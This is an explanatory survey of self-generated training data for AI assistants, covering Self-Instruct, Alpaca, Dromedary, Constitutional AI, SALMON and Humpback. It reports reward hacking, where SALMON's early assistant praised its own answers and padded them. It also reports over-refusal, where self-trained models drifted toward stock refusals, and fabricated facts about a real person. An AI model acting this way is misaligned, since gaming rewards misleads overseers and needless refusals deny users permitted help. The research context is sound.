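The kind of error also matters, because scattered mistakes may partly cancel, while a consistent bias always pushes the model in the same direction. The grammar examples had such a bias until Wang and colleagues reversed the order of generation. They also worried that their method could amplify social stereotypes, and that it would help most with tasks already common in GPT-3's pretraining data.

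### Unnatural Instructions

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), published the same month, used a similar method with only 15 seed examples, divided into five sets of three. Each prompt contained one set, and the model wrote a fourth example. This produced 68,478 examples. The model then rephrased the instructions in a less rigid style, which expanded the dataset to 240,670 examples.

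Honovich and colleagues took their seeds from Super-NaturalInstructions, so their new tasks started closer to existing research datasets than Self-Instruct's did. They also used a different generator, text-davinci-002, which had already been instruction-tuned, so their data was distilled. Even so, only 56.5% of a sample of 200 examples were correct, about the same as for Self-Instruct, although the two groups may have judged correctness differently.

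The researchers trained one 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 64,000 of the generated examples and another on 64,000 human-made examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on human data scored slightly higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks (54.0 against 51.9). The model trained on generated data scored higher on LMentry, a test of simple language skills (42.0 against 34.6), and rephrasing raised that score to 50.7. They estimated that a generated example cost about 2 cents and that a human-written one would cost at least 50.

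An experiment in Unnatural Instructions shows how much Self-Instruct depended on its prompts and stopping rules. Unnatural Instructions repeated its data generation on a smaller scale with the original GPT-3. The T5 model trained on the data scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote everything, and 44.2 when GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs but text-davinci-002 wrote the outputs. When GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3 often began with the correct answer and then added repetition or irrelevant text.

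Honovich and colleagues had prompted for each output without worked examples. Self-Instruct included them in its prompts and cut off the text when a new task began. Both measures probably helped GPT-3's outputs end cleanly, which they did not reliably do otherwise, and fine-tuning then trained the model to end its outputs this way without that help.

### Alpaca

Stanford's Alpaca (March 2023) applied the same approach with text-davinci-003, the InstructGPT-003 model that had rewritten the outputs in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The project's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, says the developers lowered the cost by writing a new prompt and generating 20 instructions at a time. According to Starlog, they also stopped treating classification tasks separately and generated only one instance per instruction. The stronger model apparently made some of the original precautions unnecessary.

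Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this data took three hours and cost less than $100. Five student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on Self-Instruct's everyday tasks, without knowing which model had written each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Stanford CRFM described the result as surprising for such a small model and acknowledged that the evaluation was limited.

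Alpaca copied the style of its teacher, text-davinci-003, including its relatively short answers, but was less reliable on facts. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. Stanford CRFM shut down the public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters. It also prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms barred using text-davinci-003's output to develop competing models.

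Alpaca's version of Self-Instruct became so common that people sometimes confuse it with the original. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a way to train smaller open models on data from a stronger proprietary one, which fits Alpaca but not the original.

### Self-Instruct in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use few-shot prompts to generate training tasks, but they have changed much of the surrounding process. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TCIA*, observe that methods like Self-Instruct and Alpaca often produce repetitive or irrelevant instructions after several rounds. Their method, developed at Zoom for tasks such as summarizing meetings, separates an instruction into a basic request and a set of constraints, then adds, removes or replaces constraints to create variety without changing the underlying task.

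Newer models can also reason before they write. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model analyze the seed examples and plan a new task before writing it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 generated questions and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics tests and one science test:

| Training questions and answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
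| Self-Instruct | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct questions, answers written with reasoning | 49.5% |
| Questions and answers both written with reasoning | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over Self-Instruct came from better answers, as in the 2022 experiment with rewritten outputs. Discarding questions that the model answered inconsistently raised accuracy further, to 57.2%.

Yu and colleagues also tested ordinary requests, using a reward model to choose between responses. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 46.8 on two model-judged benchmarks after training on prompts from real users, 47.4 with Self-Instruct prompts, and 53.9 with prompts written after reasoning. Filtering poor prompts out of the first two sets reversed Self-Instruct's small lead, raising the average to 50.7 with users' prompts and 49.1 with Self-Instruct prompts.

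Researchers disagree about how much human material to start with. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model invents its prompts by playing different personas, without any human-written prompts. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses about 18 million templates drawn from real users' queries. It combines them with human-written documents to make billions of training pairs, enough to pretrain a model on instructions from scratch.

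Self-Instruct also generates all of its data before training, without checking what the model still needs to learn. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) identifies this as a common weakness of such methods. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a system called Agentic Self-Instruct. An AI agent has one model write questions based on a document, and then a weak model and a strong model try to answer them. For questions about computer science papers, the agent accepted a question only if the strong model averaged at least 65%, the weak model scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Otherwise it gave feedback and asked for another question.

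An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds produced questions that were too easy. The researchers then trained the weak model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,300 of the accepted questions. Its score on a set of similarly hard questions rose from 0.366 to 0.632. Training on the same number of questions from CoT-Self-Instruct raised it to 0.500.

Some questions were too hard to be useful for training. When Kulikov and colleagues turned to legal documents, CoT-Self-Instruct's questions were so difficult that the weak model averaged only 0.159 and often scored zero. A model can learn little by reinforcement from a question it fails on every attempt. The agent therefore had to make the legal questions easier, and the weak model's average rose to 0.283.

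## Dromedary: answers generated under sixteen written principles

The weak point of Self-Instruct was the answers GPT-3 wrote. In May 2023, Sun and colleagues tried to get better answers without using a stronger model. In their method, SELF-ALIGN, they gave a base model a page of rules about how an assistant should answer, along with a few worked examples, and trained the model on the answers it produced. The base model was LLaMA-65B, and the resulting assistant was Dromedary.

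According to the Dromedary paper, people contributed 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, Dromedary did better than text-davinci-003 and Alpaca on a set of test questions, but worse than ChatGPT.

### Writing the questions

Most of the questions came from ordinary Self-Instruct, in which LLaMA-65B wrote 267,597 prompts starting from the same 175 seed tasks. To widen the coverage, Sun and colleagues added a second procedure, topic-guided red-teaming. Red-teaming normally means attacking a system to find its faults. They listed 20 types of question that a language model can't answer or may get wrong, each with a sample topic and question. For questions about future events, the sample topic was "Election" and the question was "Who will win the presidential election in 2028?" Other types required legal expertise, real-time information or details of the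 user's own life.

The model first listed ten new topics of up to three words each for a question type. The researchers removed duplicates, then gave the model 20 combinations of topic and question type as hints and had it write 20 instructions. Choosing the topics separately makes the model less likely to return to the same few subjects. The process produced another 99,121 prompts.

Sun and colleagues call these prompts adversarial, which is slightly misleading. Most of the 20 sample questions are about facts a model might get wrong or information it can't access, and one is "What is the chemical formula of water?" None is a request for help with anything harmful.

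### Sixteen principles and five worked examples

The base model then answered the questions. Its prompt began with 16 principles for an assistant called Watson and five short conversations in which Watson applied them. Sun and colleagues brainstormed the principles themselves, with ideas from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. They described the list as exploratory and thought a wider group should eventually rewrite it.

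| Principle | What it asks for | Worked examples that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethical | Steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics | None |
| 2. Informative | Give accurate, relevant, up-to-date information | Unknown person, alpacas |
| 3. Helpful | Be positive, interesting and engaging | President, unknown person, weather |
| 4. Question assessment | Check that a question is valid and ethical before answering | None |
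| 5. Reasoning | Use rigorous, defensible logic | Sorting a list |
| 6. Multi-aspect | Cover several sides of a subject in depth | Alpacas |
| 7. Candor | Admit a lack of knowledge | President, unknown person, weather |
| 8. Knowledge recitation | Recite related passages from sources such as Wikipedia | Alpacas |
| 9. Static | Acknowledge having no real-time information | Weather |
| 10. Clarification | Ask for details if a question is ambiguous | Unknown person |
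| 11. Numerical sensitivity | Interpret the user's numbers correctly | Sorting a list |
| 12. Dated knowledge | Allow for knowledge that ends in 2021 | President |
| 13. Step-by-step | Give the reasoning before the answer | Sorting a list |
| 14. Balanced perspectives | Present both sides of controversial topics | None |
| 15. Creative | Write poems, stories, code and so on | Sorting a list |
| 16. Operational | Attempt tasks that a computer could carry out | Sorting a list |

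Before each answer, Watson writes "internal thoughts". In one conversation, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. In its thoughts, Watson notes that the question is about 2025 but its own knowledge ends in 2021, and that rules 3, 7 and 12 apply. It then answers that it can't predict the president in 2025, adds that Joe Biden was president in 2021, and recommends checking a current source.

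People wrote that whole example as a pattern for the model to imitate. One of the model's own prompts was "List the name of characters from the 2023 season of Stranger Things." The model wrote similar thoughts, classified the season as a future event and chose rule 12. Its answer repeated the president example almost phrase for phrase, including the advice to check the latest information. But it was less useful than the original. Where Watson had offered a relevant fact about Biden, the model said only that it had no information about the 2023 season. (As it turned out, there wasn't one.)

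Only a few of the 16 principles apply to any one question. The model writes down the relevant ones just before it answers, which probably makes it more likely to follow them. It often chooses principles 5, 13 and 15 for ordinary Self-Instruct prompts, and uses 8 and 14 more for the red-teaming prompts.

The model could also apply a principle that none of the examples cited. When asked for the most lethal drug in narcotics, the model cited rule 1 and refused to answer. The refusal was arguably too broad, since a medical reference could answer this factual question. Sun and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it provides little evidence of how reliably the model followed rule 1.

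### Why there were only sixteen

LLaMA's context window of about 2,000 tokens had to hold the principles, the worked examples, the new question, the thoughts and the answer. The principles and examples alone took about 1,800 tokens, and Sun and colleagues limited the thoughts and answer to 256.

One principle takes roughly 30 tokens, so eight more would have left almost no space for the answer. The worked examples took up even more of the prompt, and a much longer list of principles would have meant cutting some examples. Space was so tight that the name "Watson" had an advantage over "Dromedary" because it used fewer tokens.

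### Principle engraving

After Sun and colleagues filtered out low-quality answers, 258,878 question-answer pairs remained, about 71% of the number of prompts. In a step they call principle engraving, they then removed the principles, worked examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65B on the pairs. In the *Stranger Things* case, the model trained on only the request and the final answer, with no mention of rule 12. They also changed "Watson" to "Dromedary" in the answers and added 910 pairs, adapted from another project, to teach the model its name and origin.

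Let $C$ be the principles and worked examples, $x$ a question, $z$ the thoughts and $y$ the answer. The original model $p_0$ first samples thoughts and an answer:

$$(z,y) \sim p_0(z,y \mid C,x).$$

Training then adjusts a new copy of the model, $p_\theta$, to minimize

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Both $C$ and $z$ are missing from the second expression. This makes engraving a form of context distillation, except that the new model learns from sampled answers instead of matching the original model's full set of probabilities. In practice, the prompt still contained a short introduction describing Dromedary as a helpful, ethical and reliable assistant.

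### Why the trained model can beat the prompted one

Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the same model with the principles in its prompt. They suggest that training a model directly to give helpful, ethical and reliable answers helps it generalize. But they give no scores for the prompted model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

A model can surpass the source of its training data, and filtering is one likely reason. Suppose the prompted model answers well 70% of the time, and a filter removes two-thirds of the bad answers and none of the good ones. Then 87.5% of the remaining answers are good, so the new model learns from a better set of answers than the prompted model normally gives.

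The prompted model also has to choose the right principles for every question, and one bad choice can spoil an answer. As with the wrong answers in Self-Instruct's data, training may average out scattered mistakes of this kind, but not a consistent one such as refusing too readily.

There is some evidence on each side. The context-distilled model that Askell and colleagues built was slightly worse than its prompted original, though they trained it to match the original's predictions, which left little room for improvement. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, reports an experiment in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model answered 3,000 questions with five worked examples in the prompt and was then trained on those answers. When both versions received the same kind of prompt, GPT-4 preferred the trained one on 55% of 101 questions. On a second set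 of 80, the trained version won 42 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 8. These are modest leads on small tests, and the trained version still had examples in its prompt, but the results suggest that training on prompted answers can teach a model something that the prompt alone does not provide.

Developers can also leave the principles in the prompt. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and Haque, 2026) has instruction-tuned models draft a response and then reason explicitly about a set of principles. This worked better than ordinary few-shot prompting, especially at preventing rare but serious violations, and it leaves a written record of the reasoning. But it requires extra computation for every response and a model that can already follow instructions. SELF-ALIGN starts with a base model and discards the reasoning before training.

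### Verbose cloning

The engraved model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a relevant Wikipedia passage without answering the question. Both faults may have come from the previous stage, where the model had at most 256 tokens for its thoughts and answer, and rule 8 required it to recite what it knew about a subject.

Sun and colleagues tried to fix this with a final stage called verbose cloning. They gave the engraved model a new prompt describing an assistant called "Dromedary (extensive)", which specialized in long, detailed answers. The prompt also restated several of the principles in introducing the assistant. The engraved model then answered the generated questions again, with a limit of 512 tokens, and produced 358,777 longer responses. The researchers trained the original LLaMA-65B on these responses, without the request for detail in the prompt, to produce the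 final version of Dromedary.

The *Stranger Things* request therefore received a second answer, from a model whose prompt no longer included the 16 principles or the president example. That model had been trained on the answers written under the full list of principles. Since the last round of training started again from the base model, those earlier answers influenced the final Dromedary only through the intermediate model's output.

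A later version of the method, Dromedary-2, suggests that lack of space was part of the problem. Sun and colleagues built it on Llama 2, whose context window of about 4,000 tokens left room for longer worked examples. They wrote examples that began with a general statement, went into specifics and ended with another general statement. They report better performance even without verbose cloning.

Dromedary still tended to recite facts after verbose cloning. When asked about the weather in New York, the final model gave the city's population and land area. When asked who Zhiqing Sun was, it invented a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Sun is actually the first author of the Dromedary paper. Both questions closely resemble examples that people wrote by hand for the second stage, in which Watson said that it had no weather data and asked for more details about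 Sun, but the final model had lost this behavior.

### Results on the Vicuna questions

To test helpfulness, Sun and colleagues used a set of questions from the developers of Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. GPT-4 had written the questions, which cover areas such as general knowledge, writing, programming and mathematics. GPT-4 also graded the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Dromedary beat text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna.

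Dromedary lost to Vicuna despite having five times as many parameters. Vicuna's training data came from an assistant that had already learned from human feedback, which seems to have mattered more than size. For the comparison, Sun and colleagues also added sample conversations about programming and renewable energy to Dromedary's prompt to improve its responses.

Dromedary was strongest on questions that required reasoning. It outscored other LLaMA-based models, including Vicuna, on mathematics, programming, counterfactual questions and rough numerical estimates. When asked for the value of $5x^3 - 2x + 3$ at $x = 2$, Dromedary worked through the steps and correctly answered 39. Alpaca answered 1, Vicuna 19 and text-davinci-003 43.

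Dromedary did much worse against ChatGPT and Vicuna on general knowledge, common sense, role-play and writing. Sun and colleagues thought these areas required more thoroughly organized responses. Dromedary's answers could also be impersonal. Asked for a blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, it wrote something closer to an encyclopedia entry, which listed attractions and noted that one was a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Vicuna described attending a luau and visiting a museum. None of Dromedary's five original worked examples included prose in someone's voice, so the base model had little to imitate for such requests.

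Dromedary also made mistakes in its programming answers. When asked for a program to count how often "a specific word" occurs in a file, it wrote one that counts only the word "specific".

### The verbose tax

Verbose cloning improved the answers to the Vicuna questions but lowered Dromedary's scores on several multiple-choice tests, a loss Sun and colleagues call the verbose tax. For example, overall accuracy on HHH Eval, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, fell from 85% to 83%. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, though, the share of written answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 57% to 61%.

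The two kinds of test measure different abilities. In HHH Eval, the model is given two answers to the same question, and its score depends on whether it assigns a higher probability to the letter of the better answer. A model can therefore get better at writing answers without getting better at ranking them.

Sun and colleagues did not settle what caused the tax. The final stage may have used worse data, since the engraved model supplied longer answers to nearly all the prompts, including roughly 100,000 whose earlier answers the filter had removed. Each extra round of copying can also lose some of the original behavior.

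The loss on HHH Eval was small, however, and could easily be due to chance. The test has only about 200 questions, so two percentage points amount to about four of them. Most of the decline came from a miscellaneous category of about 50 questions, and the harmlessness score didn't change.

### Which parts of the method matter

Sun and colleagues did not remove principles one at a time to find out what each contributed, nor did they ask people to rate Dromedary's answers. They listed both experiments as future work.

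The first omission makes it hard to know how much the principles affected Dromedary's behavior. Dromedary scored 91% on the harmlessness part of HHH Eval, compared with 71% for LLaMA-65B, even though none of the worked examples involved a harmful request. Rule 1 may explain the improvement, but three of the five examples have Watson begin with "As an AI language model" and explain what it can't do, and the model could have learned to refuse from those. Removing rule 1 and repeating the training would help separate these explanations. Removing rule 8 might have stopped Dromedary from reciting facts about New York, or made its answers less accurate.

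Later research has shown that the worked examples in the prompt have a large effect, and that repeated self-training can amplify patterns in them. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* repeats the procedure on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 16 principles and five fixed examples, two of which were refusals. The researchers ran three rounds, each with 2,500 new questions, and used the model from each round to generate the answers for the next. By the end, 60.4% of the model's responses were stock refusals such as "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to…".

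The researchers then replaced the five examples with a pool of 48, only five of which were refusals, and drew four at random for each batch of questions. The share of stock refusals after three rounds fell to 23.4%. Even with a single round, the new examples raised the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 10, from 2.89 to 3.97. In comparisons on the Vicuna questions, the model trained with the new examples won 45, lost 32 and tied 3. Accuracy on HHH Eval hardly changed (from 70.1% to 70.5%), so the examples mainly affected how the model wrote.

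The new pool had more examples than the old one, a smaller share of refusals and more detailed answers, and ChatGPT had written about half of it before people revised the text. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to variety alone, and some of it may come from distillation.

The quality of written answers improved for three to five rounds and then declined, while the answers became shorter. Starting with questions the model found easy delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

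The closest later test of the principles themselves is *C3AI* (2025), which studied Anthropic's constitution instead of Dromedary's list. It fine-tuned one model with 58 principles and another with 15 of them. Both improved over the starting model mainly on principles that tell a model what to avoid, such as harmful content. Broad positive principles, such as benefiting humanity, were harder for the models to follow. If the same holds for SELF-ALIGN, a specific rule like number 9, on real-time information, should be easier to engrave than number 3, which asks for responses that are "positive, interesting, helpful and engaging", though the New York weather answer shows that even a specific rule can fail.

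Human ratings of Dromedary are still missing. The same team postponed them again in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Dromedary-2, saying that human evaluation is not always scalable or reproducible. People have rated other self-aligned models. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) reports 875 human ratings in which a 13-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4 on alignment with human values. However, that model started from Wizard, an instruction-tuned model, and learned from responses written after simulating their social consequences, with no fixed list of principles. The ratings therefore don't show how people would judge an assistant trained, like Dromedary, from a base model with a short list of written principles.

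## Constitutional AI and Dromedary-2: written principles as a source of rewards

Dromedary's sixteen principles influenced its training only through the answers that LLaMA wrote with those principles in its prompt. Developers can also apply a principle to existing answers. For example, they can ask a model to choose the less harmful of two responses and use its choice as a preference label. With enough of these labels, they can train a reward model and use it for reinforcement learning. SELF-ALIGN didn't include this step and trained the model only to imitate answers.

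Anthropic published this idea five months before Dromedary, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant to be harmless using 32 short principles and no human labels for harmfulness. Crowdworkers judged it more harmless than an assistant trained on such labels. The researchers still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

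The method assumes that a language model can tell which of two responses is better. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of responses with a known better answer. They wrote 217 of the pairs for this test because models already scored well over 90% on the older ones. Language models that answered these as multiple-choice questions were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, provided the language models were large and reasoned before choosing.

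### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI begins with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it tends to comply with harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They next told it to remove the harmful content, and it wrote a new answer that advised against hacking. The researchers kept only the original request and the new answer.

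Each of the 16 principles for this stage pairs a critique instruction with a revision instruction. The researchers had the model revise every answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. They also put worked examples in the prompt because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. In one example, the model explained how to steal from a grocery store, and its first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In the fourth round, the model criticized its answer because talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing indicated that the user was a child. The randomly drawn principle was probably about suitability for children. The final answer still suggested food banks but no longer mentioned that theft is illegal. On average, harmlessness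 scores from a reward model trained on human labels rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell.

Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. For large models, revising without a critique first worked almost as well. The number of principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores, though they expected a longer list to produce more varied answers.

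Constitutional AI then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. The training data also included the helpful model's responses to ordinary requests, to keep the new model useful.

### Turning a principle into a preference label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate model, usually a pretrained one, receives the conversation, both responses and one of 16 other principles. One of these principles favors the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The separate model's input ends just before the answer, A or B, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter.

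Let $q$ be the probability of A after rescaling, so that A and B add up to 1. With scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two responses, the usual loss for a reward model becomes

$$-q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

If $q$ is 0.8, this loss is lowest when A scores about 1.4 points higher than B. If $q$ is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Keeping the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

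The researchers also tried having the helpful RLHF model reason step by step before it chose. The reasoning usually committed the model to one letter, which drove the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They therefore limited $q$ to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the target gap below about 0.4 points. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

The final reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness labels generated by a model and 135,296 helpfulness labels from people. The rest of training was the same as in ordinary RLHF.

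### The human data that remained

People wrote only about 14% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning:

| Prompts | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, used in both stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Ordinary requests, used in both stages | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra harmful requests for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Extra ordinary requests for reinforcement learning | 0 | 474,300 |
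| Total | 177,792 | 1,105,777 |

Crowdworkers wrote some of the harmful requests while trying to provoke bad responses, and a pretrained model wrote more after seeing some examples. Human helpfulness judgments helped train both the starting model and the final reward model. Bai and colleagues thought extensive prompting of a pretrained model could eventually replace these judgments too, but they did not try it.

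Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels partly because crowdworkers in earlier work had rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant trained on their labels often replied only that it couldn't respond. Collecting new labels takes time, whereas a developer can rewrite a principle in minutes.

With too much reinforcement learning, the new assistant could become overly harsh or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive responses, which seemed to help. But the reward model received only labels based on the principles, not the principles themselves, so every change to a principle required new labels and retraining the reward model.

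### A reward model that takes principles as input

SALMON, the October 2023 method behind Dromedary-2, removes that requirement by giving the principles to the reward model directly. The reward model's score is $r(x,y,P)$, where $P$ is a short list of principles that the developer can change at any time.

To build Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues started from the base model LLaMA-2-70B and wrote six worked examples and 31 principles. Seventeen of the principles guided the model's answers, and the other 14 guided reinforcement learning. GPT-4 gave Dromedary-2 an average score of 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for LLaMA-2-Chat-70B, which Meta built from the same base model with extensive human feedback.

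The researchers first trained Dromedary-2 with an improved version of SELF-ALIGN, using about 150,000 prompts from existing datasets instead of prompts written by the model. The model then wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 further prompts and compared them under ten principles, which overlap with the 14 used later. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because language models can favor a response for its position.

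To build a training example for the reward model, they drew a few principles at random and reversed some of them. A reversed principle might favor offensive content or an answer that avoids the question. Sun and colleagues give this example:

| Principle | Response A | Response B | Favored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A, by 1 |
| Ethical (reversed) | 3 | 5 | A, by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A, by 1 |

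The principle with the widest margin decides the label, so A wins. If the ethical principle had not been reversed, B would have won with the same responses. A reward model can't fit both labels by learning one fixed standard for a good response, so it has to use the wording of the principles. The reversed versions also taught it to follow prohibitions, which the researchers needed later.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model received three of the 14 principles, drawn at random, for each prompt. The researchers made a principle about consistent reasoning more likely to be drawn for reasoning questions, and the ethical principle more likely to be drawn for harmful requests.

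### Stopping the assistant from praising itself

In early runs, Sun and colleagues noticed three habits that raised the assistant's score without improving its answers, a problem known as reward hacking. The assistant gave general advice instead of a solution, added unnecessary lessons (such as a similar example after solving a math problem), and praised its own answers. Developers who use RLHF usually respond to reward hacking by collecting new human preferences on the latest model's output, which Meta did weekly for LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues instead added a principle against each habit and kept the same reward model.

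The researchers tested the principle against self-praise on pairs of responses that people had already compared. With ordinary helpfulness principles, the reward model agreed with people on 72.1% of pairs. The researchers then added a passage calling the response helpful, accurate and safe, presumably to the worse response in each pair, and agreement fell to 17.3%. When they told the reward model that an assistant should avoid commenting on its own response, agreement rose to 89.8%.

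That last figure overstates how well the reward model could evaluate answers. If the praise appeared only in the worse responses, the reward model could identify them by the praise alone once it had learned to penalize it. On the unaltered pairs, the same principle gave 69.8% agreement, slightly less than before. The correction therefore worked with little loss of agreement on these pairs, but it did not improve the reward model's evaluations in general. People also had to read the assistant's output and notice the habit before they could write a principle against it.

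The researchers had to supplement the principles with rewards that a program could calculate, because the model that supplied the preference labels sometimes failed to recognize the more helpful response. One reward favored replies in the user's language. Another favored longer answers to general questions, with about 200 extra tokens earning one point, a large difference for a reward model. On reasoning questions, longer answers lost points.

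### How helpful Dromedary-2 was

MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations, in which the second turn is a follow-up request. The scores show that SELF-ALIGN had already done much of the work:

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 7.04 | 6.73 | 6.88 |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 6.34 | 6.91 |
| Dromedary-2 | 7.77 | 6.96 | 7.37 |
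| ChatGPT | 8.08 | 7.81 | 7.94 |

Before reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 was about level with LLaMA-2-Chat overall. Reinforcement learning helped most on the second turn. It also seems to have improved role-play, a weakness of the original Dromedary. In one example the researchers chose by hand, a user asked the model to speak as Elon Musk. The earlier version explained that it was a language model and couldn't fully imitate a real person, while the final version answered in character.

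LLaMA-2-Chat did better than Dromedary-2 on AlpacaEval, another test with GPT-4 as the judge. It beat text-davinci-003 on 92.7% of 805 prompts, compared with 88.3% for Dromedary-2. Dromedary-2's advantage on MT-Bench therefore doesn't establish that it was the more helpful assistant, and the reward for length may have improved its scores on both tests.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary-2 sometimes invented facts and made reasoning errors, which they thought might come from limitations of the reward model. They also warn that principles can conflict in ways that are hard to predict, and that randomly drawn principles may not include the one a question needs.

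"SALMON: Self-Alignment with Instructable Reward Models" presents Dromedary-2 as proof that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback, but its reward model was first trained on 160,000 human preferences collected by Anthropic, more than the number of human comparisons used for the Constitutional AI reward model. After this first step, the reward model agreed with people on 71.8% of helpfulness pairs and 70.3% of harmlessness pairs. Dromedary-2 without any preference training, prompted to choose the better response, agreed on 68.4% and 54.3%. The test pairs came from the same Anthropic dataset, which favors a model trained on it, but the human labels still appear to have contributed a good deal to judgments of harm.

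### Before the answer, after it, or as a score

| | SELF-ALIGN | Constitutional AI | SALMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| When principles apply | Before the answer | After the answer, in revisions and labels | After the answer, as part of its score |
| How principles are chosen | By the model, for each question | At random | At random, with adjusted odds for some prompts |
| Starting model | Base model | Model with RLHF for helpfulness | Base model, trained first with SELF-ALIGN |
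| After a principle changes | Write new answers and fine-tune again | Write new labels and retrain the reward model | Change the reward model's input and continue training |

SELF-ALIGN lets the model choose principles that suit the question, but all the principles have to fit in one prompt. Constitutional AI uses one principle at a time, so its list can be much longer. Sun and colleagues noted in 2023 that Anthropic's assistant Claude used at least 58 principles. But a randomly chosen principle may have little to do with the question, as in the shoplifting example.

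The starting models differ because critique is demanding. A base model can imitate five worked examples, but Constitutional AI needs a model that can find and correct faults in its own answers. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) tested Constitutional AI on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Harmlessness improved by 40%, but helpfulness fell by 9% and the model showed signs of collapse, a decline in quality from training on its own flawed output. The paper recommends having a stronger model check the revisions. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found large differences between model families. Small models could recognize harmful content in a safety test, but some were much worse at using that knowledge to criticize their own answers.

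SALMON gives the designer the quickest way to correct a fault, but there is limited evidence of how far this control extends. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-Chat further with principles that left out safety, hoping to reduce unnecessary refusals. Its MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.95, and MT-Bench does not measure refusals.

Later work has built on both approaches. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that also takes principles as input but writes out its reasoning before it scores and ranks a set of responses. Anthropic now has Claude use a much longer constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

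## Humpback: instructions written for existing web pages

Self-Instruct, Dromedary and Constitutional AI train an assistant on responses that a model wrote. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta instead took the responses from web pages and had a model write only the instructions. They started with LLaMA base models and 3,200 human-written examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter version of their assistant, Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 on 83.71% of the prompts in AlpacaEval.

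The idea comes from backtranslation, which pairs human-written text with a machine-made input. Applying it to assistants assumes that the web already contains text that would make a good answer to some request, and that a model can infer the request from the text.

### Training a model to work backward

The 3,200 examples came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. Li and colleagues used only the first request and response from English conversations, and only when annotators had ranked the response highest.

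Let $x$ be an instruction and $y$ a response. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to predict $y$ from $x$. Li and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA in this way, and trained another copy on the same pairs in reverse, to minimize

$$-\log p(x \mid y).$$

If a pair consists of a request for a pancake recipe and the recipe itself, this backward model learns to produce the request from the recipe.

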